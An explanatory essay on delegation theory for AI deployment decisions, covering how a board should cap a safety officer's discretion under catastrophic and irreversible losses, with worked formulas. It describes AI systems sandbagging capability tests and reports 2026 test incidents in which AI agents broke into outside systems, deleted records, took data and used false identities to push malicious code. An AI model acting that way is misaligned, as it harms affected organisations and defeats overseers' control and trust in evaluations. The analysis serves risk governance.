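# How much discretion to give a safety decision-maker when errors can be catastrophic and irreversible

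## The task: deciding how much freedom an informed expert gets

Delegation theory is the branch of economics that studies how tightly an authority should limit the choices of an expert who knows more than it does. Legislatures set such limits for judges when they fix minimum and maximum sentences for a crime, and governments set them for central banks. Loose limits let experts act on what they know, but also let them pursue aims that the authority does not share.

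The best-known answers are based on the assumptions that a mistake towards risk is no worse than an equal mistake towards caution, and that a small mistake does very little harm. These assumptions suit tariffs or price controls better than nuclear reactors, dangerous pathogens or advanced AI, where a single step too far may cause irreversible harm.

Suppose a company has just trained a new AI model and must decide how widely to release it. The board has final authority, but the directors cannot interpret the safety tests with any confidence. The company's safety officer can, because her team ran them. The options, from narrowest to widest, are to keep the model inside the company, give it to a few vetted testers, offer it to paying customers with the most dangerous functions switched off, or open it to anyone with an internet connection. The board lets the safety officer decide, but limits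 how widely she may release the model.

The board is the *principal*, which holds the authority and decides how much of it to hand over. The safety officer is the *delegate* (economists usually write "agent", which now means something else in AI). She knows the *state*, written θ, and the board does not. The state is the level of access that would be right for this model, judged by the board's aims. Her *lean*, written b, is the constant gap between the level she would pick and the level the board would pick if it knew the state. An officer whose bonus depends on launches may lean towards risk, while one who will be blamed for any accident but get no credit for a successful product may lean towards caution. The *delegation set* is the list of levels she may choose from. Its highest level is a *cap* and its lowest is a *floor*. Her *discretion* is the share of states in which the level she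 prefers is on the list.

### Why the board sets limits instead of paying for good decisions

In principle, the board could let the officer choose freely and use her pay to align her interests with its own. In the simplest model, a salary deduction proportional to the level she approves would exactly cancel a constant bias toward higher levels. Most of the economics of incentives is about schemes like this.

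Delegation theory deals with cases where payments can't be used to influence the decision-maker's choices. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, point to legal rules, which may bar payments between a regulator and the firm it regulates, and to social and ethical objections. Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, adds that paying people for the visible part of a job can distort the parts that nobody sees. If a government thought its judges too lenient and rewarded them for longer sentences, the judges might also rule differently on debatable points of law. Similarly, a safety officer who lost money with every step towards release might change how hard her team tests or what it writes down.

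Paying her by results instead of by decisions is also difficult, because the board can learn little from a year without accidents about whether she chose well. Disasters are rare, so most reckless approvals end without one. If a disaster does happen, a fine on one person's salary would be far smaller than the loss.

If the board can't use payments to influence the officer, it can only decide which actions to permit. Asking her to report her findings under a published rule that assigns a level of access to each report is equivalent to giving her a list of permitted levels. She would file whichever report gets her the level she likes best, so she is in effect choosing from all the levels the rule can produce. Ball and Gao (2023) note this equivalence in *Benefiting from Bias* for rules that involve no randomness.

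For the same reason, the board cannot correct for the officer's lean by subtracting it from whatever she asks for. If it announced that it would, she would ask for that much more. Amador and Bagwell state the general result: wherever the action rises smoothly with the state, it has to be exactly the action that the delegate prefers. The board can set a limit or remove a range of options from the list, but it cannot get her to compromise between her preference and its own.

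Bengt Holmström defined and first analysed this problem in 1977 and returned to it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). Armstrong reports that in the later work Holmström proved, under fairly general conditions, that a best list exists and that a delegate whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get more discretion. He mostly assumed that the list would be an *interval rule*, an unbroken range between a floor and a cap, though he had shown in 1977 that no other list does better in one example, which has since become the standard one.

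### The running example: equal likelihoods and squared errors

θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. At 0 the model should stay inside the company, and 1 is the widest access that could ever be right, though the officer could approve something wider. If she approves level *a*, the board's loss is (a − θ)². Economists call this *quadratic loss*. Doubling the error quadruples the loss, whether the access is too wide or too narrow. The officer's own loss is (a − θ − b)², so she would like to approve θ + b. We assume that b is positive, meaning she leans towards risk, and smaller than one half.

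With free choice she always overshoots by b, and the board always loses b².

Now let the board set a cap, c, somewhere above b. For every state up to c − b the officer still gets her wish and the board still loses b². In higher states she would like more than c, so she takes c, and the board loses (c − θ)². Adding up over all the states gives the expected loss:

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from θ = c − b to θ = 1,

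which simplifies to

L(c) = b²c + (1 − c)³/3 − 2b³/3.

The slope of L is b² − (1 − c)², which is negative while c is below 1 − b and positive afterwards, so the loss is smallest at **c = 1 − b**. The officer takes her preferred level when θ + b ≤ 1 − b, or θ ≤ 1 − 2b. Because all states are equally likely, her discretion is also **1 − 2b**. With this cap, the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3. The board doesn't need a floor, since an officer with this lean never asks for less than b.

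The alternative to both is a *fixed rule*, which prescribes one level whatever the tests show. The best fixed level is 0.5, and its expected loss is the variance of θ, 1/12 (about 0.0833).

With a lean of 0.2, free choice costs the board 0.0400, the best cap (at 0.8) costs 0.0293 and the fixed rule costs 0.0833. The officer is free in 60 per cent of states. For other leans the formulas give:

| Lean b | Best cap | Share of states in which the delegate is free | Loss, free choice | Loss, best cap | Loss, fixed rule |
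|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

An officer with a lean of 0.3 and full freedom is already worse for the board than no officer. If the board caps her choices, she remains worth consulting until her lean reaches one half, when the best cap is the same as the fixed rule.

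At b = 0.2 the saving comes entirely from the upper 40 per cent of states. In the lower 60 per cent the cap changes nothing, and the board still loses 0.04 each time. In the upper 40 per cent the officer takes 0.8, while the right level ranges from 0.6 to 1. The cap is too high by up to 0.2 in some of these states and too low by up to 0.2 in others, but on average it is exactly right. Ball and Gao show that, in general, the best cap is the level the principal would choose knowing only that the state is high enough for the cap to bind.

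A cap of 0.7 or 0.9 would raise the board's expected loss from 0.0293 to about 0.031, so a small error in setting the limit does little harm here. The direction of the officer's lean doesn't matter either. If the officer leans towards caution by 0.2, the best rule is a floor at 0.2, and the expected losses are the same. Both results come from quadratic loss, which treats approving 0.2 too much and approving 0.2 too little as equally bad.

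### When a single range is the best list

Holmström's example left open how far the result extends. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek answered this for quadratic losses. They worked out the best list for any distribution of the states, including when the lean changes continuously with the state. The best list need not be an unbroken range, but they give the conditions under which it is and show that these hold when the preferences of principal and delegate are close enough. Amador and Bagwell later extended the conditions to payoffs of other shapes.

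Single-peaked preferences and quadratic losses do not guarantee that an interval rule is best, though summaries of this literature sometimes say they do. The answer also depends on how the lean changes with the state. Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991, as Ball and Gao recount, that a list of just two actions can be best if the lean changes steeply enough. Even when the lean is constant, the answer depends on how likely the different states are.

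To see why, suppose the board puts a small *gap* in the officer's list, a forbidden stretch with permitted actions on both sides, by removing all levels within δ of some point in the range where she is free. When her preferred level falls in the gap, she goes to the nearer edge. If all states are equally likely, she moves up as often as down, so her average lean stays at b, but the added scatter raises the board's average loss in those states by δ²/3. A gap therefore does harm in the running example.

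Suppose instead that high states are much rarer than low ones. Then her preferred level falls more often in the lower half of the band, so she moves down more often than up, and the hole removes some of her lean. For a narrow band, the extra loss is (δ²/3)(1 + br), where r is the proportional rate at which the likelihood of a state changes as θ rises. When r is below −1/b, the extra loss is negative and the board gains from the hole.

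This matches the condition Ball and Gao state for a constant lean, that the likelihood must not fall at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. For b = 0.2, the hole becomes worthwhile when the likelihood falls by about 39 per cent or more with each 0.1 increase in θ. A board that expects nearly every new model to merit only narrow access might well hold such beliefs. A smaller lean requires a steeper fall, which is why Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, could show that a cap is best for small leans under any smooth distribution.

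### What the standard result takes for granted

Six assumptions stand behind these results, and the prospect of catastrophe puts some of them under much more strain than others.

- Payoffs are smooth and concave: each further step past the right level costs at least as much as the last, with no sudden drop. Amador and Bagwell need this even though they go beyond quadratic loss. A steeper penalty for risk than for caution is compatible with it. A point beyond which a containment fails or an attacker gets a working weapon is not.
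- States lie within known bounds. In the running example θ never leaves the stretch from 0 to 1, so an officer with a lean of 0.2 can never cost the board more than 0.04. Where the worst case has no clear ceiling, a few extreme states can dominate the average that the board is trying to minimise.
- The principal knows how likely each state is, and knows the lean as well. To place the cap the board needs the average of θ over the high states, and for a kind of accident that has never happened it has no record from which to estimate that.
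- The delegate knows the state. This one is doubtful for new technology whether or not the harm is large, because tests can miss a dangerous capability.
- The decision happens once. The officer picks a level, the loss falls due, and the story ends. In reality a company can often start with narrow access, watch, and widen later, while it cannot call back model weights that the public has downloaded. A one-off model gives the cautious first step no credit for keeping the later choice open.
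- The principal keeps to the limits it has set. This is harder than it looks, because below the cap the officer's choice gives away what she knows. If she approves 0.5 and the board knows that her lean is 0.2, it can infer that the right level is 0.3, and it will want to overrule her. If she expects that, she will ask for more. Alonso and Matouschek (2007) study principals who can only partly bind themselves, and find that a cap remains the best arrangement in some cases while in others the delegate should have no discretion.

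Catastrophic harm most directly affects the assumptions of smoothness, bounds, known probabilities and a single decision. Large stakes also tempt the board to break its promise, since a board that suspects a disaster will want to step in, but the model can accommodate a weak promise.

Ball and Gao model a delegate who does not know the state from the start, has to spend effort to learn it, and may fail. The best list of permitted actions can then have a gap around the action he would choose in ignorance, because removing that option gives him a reason to find out which side is right. Under some conditions the principal even prefers a slightly biased delegate to an unbiased one, because the principal loses less by applying this pressure to a biased delegate. For the safety officer, the gap would mean forbidding the moderate level of access that she would approve without running the tests.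 That is sound advice if the worry is that she won't make the effort to run them, but it is much less attractive if an officer who has learned nothing might then pick the riskier side of the gap.

### Delegation models for advanced AI

The work closest to the board's problem is *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026). Its setup is almost the same as the running example, with the AI system itself as the delegate. The cap represents a limit on the system's spending, use of tools or authority to act, and when the lean is known, the best cap is again 1 − b. The paper adds uncertainty about the system's capability, meaning the highest action it can take.

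The designer tests the system and sets the cap according to the score. A capable system can deliberately underperform, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, but a weak one cannot fake ability. So the cap must never be looser for a lower score, or capable systems would fail the test on purpose. If more capable systems lean less, testing lets the designer do as well as if it knew everything about each system, but if they lean more, testing gains nothing over a single cap for all systems.

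When that single cap binds, it equals 1 minus the square root of the average of b² among the systems able to reach it. If half of those systems lean by 0.1 and half by 0.3, the cap is 0.776. This is slightly tighter than the 0.8 that suits a known lean of 0.2, because squaring gives large leans more weight. Armstrong similarly concluded in 1995 that human delegates should have less discretion the more likely they are to be untrustworthy.

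Bergemann and colleagues liken their scheme to the published policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which make deployment depend on evaluated capability. They call the setting "certainly oversimplified". They also consider only caps, which they say are not always the best list, though close to it in their simulations.

Two other papers ask related questions. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a designer who does not know whether an AI adviser wants to help or do harm, and who chooses what information and how much discretion to give it to limit the damage. The model has only two actions, so it does not address how far to go along a scale. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask whether to delegate at all. They find that delegating every kind of decision requires near-perfect agreement in values, but delegating one particular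 kind can make sense despite a real difference in values if the AI is accurate enough or can do things the human cannot. They also object that the classic models assume the delegate's bias is known, which they consider unrealistic for AI.

No published work on advanced AI appears to solve the specific case where a human officer makes a graded decision and errors in one direction are far more harmful than errors in the other. Bergemann and colleagues come closest, but in their model the human principal loses exactly as much when a system goes 0.2 too far as when it stops 0.2 short.

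## Describing the harm: one-sided, sudden, heavy-tailed or irreversible

Before the board can replace the squared error with a more realistic formula, it has to say what kind of harm it fears. People call harm catastrophic when it grows faster and faster as a decision goes too far, when it arrives all at once past some point, when it is usually small but occasionally enormous, or when nobody can undo it. One accident can be all of these, but each needs its own formula because each calls for a different limit. The board should lower the officer's cap if harm grows steeply, but if nobody can undo the harm, it may do better to start with a low cap and raise it as it learns more.

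In the formulas, x is the *excess*, the level she approves minus the right level (x = a − θ). A positive x means too much access, and a negative x means too little. Quadratic loss is x².

### Steep one-sided loss

An anaesthetist who gives slightly too little has a restless patient and can top up the dose. One who gives too much may stop the patient's breathing. The usual formula for harm of this kind is

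loss = e^(kx) − kx − 1.

The loss is zero when the action is exactly right. When x is positive, the exponential term soon outgrows the rest. As x becomes more negative, that term fades and the loss rises in a nearly straight line. Economists call the formula *linex*, short for linear-exponential. A larger value of k, the *steepness*, makes the loss more lopsided.

| Steepness k | Loss at x = +0.2 | Loss at x = −0.2 | Ratio |
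|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 1.14 | 3.87 |

These figures can be compared only within a row, because a larger k also magnifies small errors in both directions. Near zero the formula is approximately k²x²/2, so dividing it by k²/2 gives tiny errors the same loss as in the running example. With k = 10, the loss is then 0.088 for an excess of 0.2 and 0.023 for a shortfall of 0.2, compared with 0.040 for either under quadratic loss.

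How much worse an excess is than an equal shortfall depends on the size of the error as well as on k. With k = 10, an excess of 0.05 is only 1.4 times as bad as an equal shortfall, but an excess of 0.4 is 16 times as bad. A board that trusts its officer to stay within 0.05 of the right level could keep using x² as a reasonable approximation.

### The cliff

A river one centimetre below the top of a levee does no damage, and one centimetre above it floods the town. To describe this, the board can add a fixed penalty D to the ordinary loss as soon as the excess passes a margin m:

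loss = x² when x ≤ m, and x² + D when x > m.

Suppose the threshold m is 0.1 and the extra loss D from crossing it is 1. An excess of 0.10 causes a loss of 0.01, while an excess of 0.11 causes a loss of 1.01. Under free choice, an officer who leans towards risk by 0.09 never crosses the threshold, but one who leans by 0.11 always does. Under quadratic loss alone, the two officers' losses would be nearly the same.

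In practice the board won't know where the edge is. If it thinks m is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4, an excess of 0.2 has an even chance of passing it, and the expected loss is 0.04 + D/2. The expected loss then rises gradually with the excess, even though the actual loss jumps at the edge. But the officer still gets no warning before she reaches the edge. If she has gone 0.19 too far without trouble, she has learned only that the edge isn't below 0.19. With a steep loss, she would have seen damage mounting.

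### The heavy tail

When losses have a heavy tail, extreme losses occur more often than a bell curve would predict. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), a paper on how US agencies should weigh extreme risks, contrasts human height with stock prices. The tallest person on record stood 8 feet 11 inches, not much more than one and a half times the average. But between 1871 and 2021, the S&P 500 share index once rose by 50.3 per cent in a month, whereas a bell curve with the same average and spread would have predicted a record of about 16 per cent. Pandemics, earthquakes and wars also have heavy tails.

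The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is a *power law*. Above some minimum size z₀, the chance that a loss exceeds z is

P(loss > z) = (z₀/z)^α.

A power-law distribution has a heavier tail when its exponent α is smaller. With α = 1.2, the worst 1 per cent of accidents cause about 46 per cent of all the harm, compared with about 6 per cent in an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. If a board has seen 50 accidents drawn from this power law, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them belonged to the worst 1 per cent, so an average based on its own records would probably be too low.

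Two experts can also agree about ordinary cases and disagree about the extremes. Phillips-Robins gives the example of global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, where the standard estimate leaves a 5 per cent chance of more than five degrees. With a bell curve, there is little chance of warming above about six degrees, but with a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of warming above ten degrees is more than 1 per cent.

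### Irreversibility

To describe harm that nobody can undo, the board needs at least two decisions in a row. Call today's action a₁ and tomorrow's a₂, and let A₂(a₁) be the set of actions that remain possible tomorrow after a₁ today. The total loss is

(a₁ − θ)² + (a₂ − θ)², where a₂ must come from A₂(a₁).

If the company offers the model through its own servers, it can change or withdraw access at any time, so A₂ contains every level. If it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, A₂ contains only levels at least as wide as today's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, adds that such a model's safeguards are easier to remove and that people can run it where no one is monitoring.

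Suppose the officer approves 0.8 today and everyone learns tomorrow that the right level was 0.3. If the company can narrow access, it loses 0.25 once. If it can't, it loses 0.25 in every later period, or 2.5 over ten periods. If the officer instead approves 0.3 when 0.8 was right, the company loses 0.25 once, because it can widen access the next day. The loss in each period is symmetric, but the ten-period total is ten times larger for the mistake the company can't reverse. Economists call the gain from keeping later choices open *option value*.

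Irreversible does not mean large. Publishing the weights of a harmless model is just as final as publishing those of a dangerous one.

### Harm from AI on record

Some of the harm from AI is well documented. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, though systematic data on how common and severe these are is still limited. These harms are numerous, and each is bounded. For a board, they resemble the steep loss more than the cliff, because they increase as access widens.

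The evidence relevant to catastrophe is newer. In 2026 several developers found that AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had reached real outside systems during safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find these incidents, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

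Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (November 2026) describes the effects of these three cases and of a fourth that came to light later. One Claude model downloaded user data from a real business and deleted records. Another read a user's personal information, a third got into accounts unrelated to its task, and a fourth uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the incident did not affect the data of OpenAI's customers and that it was discovered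 several days after it happened.

Many other attempts did little or no damage, sometimes because a person or a filter stopped them. The Associated Press reports that one agent entered an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, which held only aggregate figures, and another sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Attempts on websites of the US Education Department and the Canadian national archives failed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, reports that investigators found no resulting harm.

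Most of what the developers could not take back was information. A company can delete its own copy of stolen data, but it can't be sure that no other copy exists, especially when the data has been public. Late discovery made this worse, because nobody can start to reverse a harm before finding out about it. The agent entered the Australian portal on 18 June, and the public heard of it on 24 September from the prime minister, who complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

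The rates in these reports differ because the tests were set up differently. Ten in 122 is about 8 per cent, while three in 141,000 is about 0.002 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its models reached the internet because of a configuration error in an outside company's test environment, whereas the British testers had granted access on purpose. In both cases the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so neither figure is a failure rate for products on sale. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Because the count relies on reports, part of the rise may come from people paying more attention.

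None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but that is only weak evidence that the worst cases are very unlikely. If each of 141,000 runs had the same independent chance of ending in disaster, and none did, we could rule out with 95 per cent confidence only chances above about 1 in 47,000. A chance of 1 in 47,000 is still far too high if D is large enough, and the next model may be more capable than any on record. Even a heavy-tailed distribution produces runs of small incidents most of the time.

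Experts also disagree about what to call these events. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Bengio and colleagues keep the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and OpenAI did regain control. No event on record meets their definition. A board that uses "loss of control" in its rules as the threshold for catastrophe has to say which meaning it intends, because agents have already crossed that threshold in Russell's sense.

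### Forecasts of catastrophe

The evidence on worse harm consists only of models, laboratory experiments and opinions. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. Some experts think human extinction is plausible. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time lacked those abilities and that agents reliably failed on longer tasks. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, so it does not include the intrusion at Hugging Face the following summer, which agents kept up for about two and a half days. In preliminary findings published in July 2026, the UN's own scientific panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (UN, 2026).

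Biological weapons seem the closest case to a harm that rises suddenly past a threshold. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. That leaves a board unsure whether the threshold is near or far. Bengio and colleagues say that physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting materials, may still hold people back, but that how much is difficult to assess.

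Estimates of the probability of disaster range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent. In the largest survey, conducted in 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for strict limits, reports that 38 per cent of respondents to the same survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

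Individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and 46 per cent from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives a range from effectively zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

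Estimates of the probability of doom vary partly because of who answers. Field found that many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate before the talks was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to people having chosen to attend. Estimates also vary because some people count only extinction as doom, while others include any permanent loss of human power.

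The expected loss from a cliff is the probability of going over it times D. If the board gives every respondent's opinion equal weight, it needs the mean probability, 16.2 per cent. Using the mean instead of the more often quoted median makes the expected loss about three times as large. Neither figure is the risk from one release, because the survey question covered all future AI advances, with no end date. If a thousand release decisions shared a 5 per cent risk equally, each would carry about 0.005 per cent. In practice a few decisions would carry most of the risk, and they can't be identified from any survey. These forecasts are a reason to include a catastrophe in the loss function, but the officer can't use them to find the edge for the model in front of her.

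### The case against too much caution

There are good arguments that caution leads to larger losses than the formulas so far imply, and each argument changes the loss function in a different way.

People can die when a safety decision-maker delays a useful product. Phillips-Robins imagines a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years, with a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials have missed a serious long-term danger to millions of users. A regulator who looks only at the worst outcome must reject it. Yet even if the hidden danger killed five million people, a 0.001 per cent chance of it amounts to 50 expected deaths. An AI model that helps to find treatments could present the same choice, and incident reports would not include the patients who died waiting.

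To count the harm of withholding access, the board can add a penalty v for each unit withheld, so that the loss when x is negative becomes e^(kx) − kx − 1 − vx. With k = 10, v would have to be about 16 before a shortfall of 0.2 produced as much loss as an excess of 0.2. That v is larger than the slope of 10 that the formula already gives to large shortfalls. Whether delay does that much harm depends on the model. The formula at least has a suitable shape, because its loss is nearly linear for large shortfalls and the harm from waiting tends to grow in proportion to the wait.

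Too much caution can also lead to catastrophe. Research on new pathogens might cause a pandemic, but it might also provide the means to stop one. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that a US agency is far more likely to add to catastrophic risk by failing to act than by acting rashly. When errors in both directions can be catastrophic, the loss function needs a second cliff, with a penalty D′ once x falls below −m′. A cap on the officer's discretion can itself push the decision over this cliff. If the right level is 0.9 and the cap is 0.5, she will be 0.4 short however well she judges the risk.

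Caution can also be irreversible. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. If a ban in one year means that no one can approve wide access for the next ten, A₂ loses its upper levels. The earlier calculation then reverses, and approving 0.3 when 0.8 was right produces a loss of 0.25 in every period. This is a serious objection to permanent bans and laws that are hard to amend, but a much weaker one to holding back a model's weights for six months, since the company can still publish them afterwards.

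A different argument is that holding back achieves nothing if a rival goes ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* attributes this view to Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation but builds it anyway because he believes others would do so without him. If someone else will cause the same disaster with probability q whatever the officer decides, the penalty that depends on her decision shrinks from D to (1 − q)D. The argument is sound for a single company that can't influence the others. But if every company reasons this way, each helps to make q large, which is a reason to set a limit that binds them all rather than to give each officer a looser one.

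Finally, a catastrophe is not an infinite loss. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a sufficiently heavy tail can make the expected loss infinite under standard assumptions, but Phillips-Robins replies that extinction limits how bad things can get, and that people accept small risks of death for other things they value. If D were infinite, any chance of disaster would outweigh any benefit, so the board would always choose the narrowest level and would have no use for an officer.

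If D is finite, the board can weigh a release's benefit against the catastrophic risk it adds. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner gave $600 trillion as a minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction. Using that figure, a release worth $1 billion to society is worth making if it adds less than about 1 in 600,000 to the chance of extinction, and one worth $60 billion if it adds less than 1 in 10,000. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the same comparison to AI as a whole, asking how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth.

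Raising D tenfold lowers the acceptable risk tenfold, so the answer is only as good as the estimate of D, and those estimates are poor. Many are far higher than Posner's. Livermore objects that adding up the value of each life lost leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Including them would raise D, whereas the usual discounting of future costs lowers it. At 5 per cent a year, a trillion-dollar harm five hundred years from now counts for little more than $25 today.

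A large but finite D also lets a cautious officer stop anything by claiming a tiny chance of extinction that the directors can't check. Posner's own example is some scientists' fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. Phillips-Robins answers that people should consider more extreme claims less likely before seeing evidence, so that beyond some point a larger claimed disaster should count for less. He would also require a plausible explanation in words alongside the numbers, which a board could ask its officer to provide.

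These objections give the board reason to count the losses from delay and to check what its own cap might cause, but they do not justify a symmetric loss. For a decision like publishing weights, the company can correct an overly cautious choice but not a reckless one, and D can be very large even if it is finite.

### What the designer has to decide first

Some of these questions don't have good answers yet, but a designer who can't answer one should at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

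- Does harm grow gradually or jump? Tests at each successive level of access can help, as can records of near misses. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident", in which a highly capable agent breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight without anyone directing it to. The Eurasia Review article proposes that reports of such incidents should state what the agent's assignment was, which boundary it crossed, how the operators contained it and what followed. Enough reports of that kind might show whether small breaches lead to small harm.
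- How much worse is going too far than stopping short? The directors can settle this among themselves by saying how much worse an excess of 0.2 would be than a shortfall of 0.2. "Twice as bad" corresponds to a k of about 5, and "four times" to about 10. They should have estimates of the benefits of release in front of them when they answer, and include the people who would be waiting.
- How large is the worst case? Bengio and colleagues name three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how bad a loss of control could be: how critical the systems are that it works with, what resources it can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. The company can list all three before release. It can't measure the harm of a disaster that has never happened, so D will remain a judgement, and the board should try several values.
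- Do a few extreme events account for most of the harm? A developer's own incidents can't answer this, for the reasons given by the power law. Longer records from pandemics, wars or industrial accidents can at least show which kinds of hazard have had heavy tails.
- What could the company still undo, and how fast? It can time a drill in which staff detect a problem and withdraw access. The delays of 2026 suggest that the clock should start when the harm begins and not when someone notices it. For published weights the answer is known in advance.
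- What would happen if the company waited? A limited release gives some evidence of the benefits that others are missing. Whether a rival would soon offer the same thing is harder to judge, and the officer's own view deserves some suspicion, since an officer with a lean in either direction has a motive to shade the answer.

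## Setting the limit when too much risk costs more than too little

The board can recalculate the officer's cap using a formula for one-sided harm. She still leans towards risk by 0.2, and θ is still equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The only change is how much the board loses when she takes too much risk. The numbers below for the running example are original calculations that don't appear to be in any published paper.

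### What makes a cap the best one

If the board raises the cap very slightly, the officer's choice changes only in states where the cap was stopping her, and there she moves up with it. The move does harm in states where the cap was already above the right level and helps in states where it was below. The cap is in the right place when the harm and the benefit cancel out.

Economists call the change in loss from a small increase in the level the *marginal loss*. At the best cap, the marginal loss averages zero across the states where the cap binds. Amador and Bagwell prove this for any smooth, concave payoff and any continuous distribution of states. They split the principal's expected payoff into the states where a floor binds, those where the delegate is free, and those where a cap binds, then work out how the total changes as the cap moves. The state on the border between free and capped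 drops out of the calculation because the delegate's preferred level there is exactly the cap. The same argument gives the best floor, using the states where the floor binds.

When the loss is the squared error, the marginal loss is proportional to the error, so the rule only requires the cap to be right on average in the states where it binds. Being right on average is not enough when too much risk causes a larger loss than too little.

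When all states are equally likely, there is a shortcut. Write L(x) for the board's loss when the excess is x. Adding up the marginal loss over a run of equally likely states gives the difference between the loss at one end and the loss at the other. In the lowest state where the cap binds, the officer is b too high. In the highest state, where θ = 1, she is 1 − c too low. So as the cap rises, the slope of the board's expected loss is

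L(b) − L(−(1 − c)).

The best cap makes this slope zero, which means **the largest shortfall the cap can cause should be exactly as bad as the excess the officer chooses when she is free**. The slope always increases with c, so only one cap meets this condition. The shortcut also works when the loss has a jump, a case that Amador and Bagwell's proof excludes.

With squared errors, a shortfall of b is as bad as an excess of b, which gives the earlier answer of 1 − b. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) uses the same case as a benchmark and gives a cap of 0.8 for a lean of 0.1. Its scale runs from 0 to 1 and measures what the delegate wants. In the running example, an officer with that lean wants levels from 0.1 to 1.1, so the same cap is at 0.9, which equals 1 − b.

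### The cap under a steep loss

For the steep one-sided loss, e^(kx) − kx − 1, the rule becomes

(e^(kb) − e^(−k(1−c)))/k = 1 − c + b.

There is no simple formula for c, but a spreadsheet can find it quickly. Directors who think an excess of 0.2 is about four times as bad as an equal shortfall would choose k = 10. The officer's usual excess of 0.2 then produces a loss of 4.39. A shortfall of 0.54 is equally bad, so the best cap is 0.46. The officer gets the level she wants only when θ is below 0.26.

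When the cap binds, the right level averages about 0.63, which is where a board with symmetric losses would want the cap in those states. The steep loss from too much risk lowers the cap to 0.46 because it gives the states from 0.26 to 0.46, where that cap is too high, as much total weight as the states from 0.46 to 1, where it is too low.

The table shows the best limits for an officer who leans by 0.2 in each direction.

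| Steepness k | Best cap, lean towards risk | Discretion | Best floor, lean towards caution | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic loss | 0.80 | 60% | 0.20 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 57% | 0.18 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.15 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 26% | 0.12 | 68% |
| 12 | 0.28 | 8% | 0.11 | 69% |
| 12.7 | 0.20 | 0% | 0.11 | 69% |

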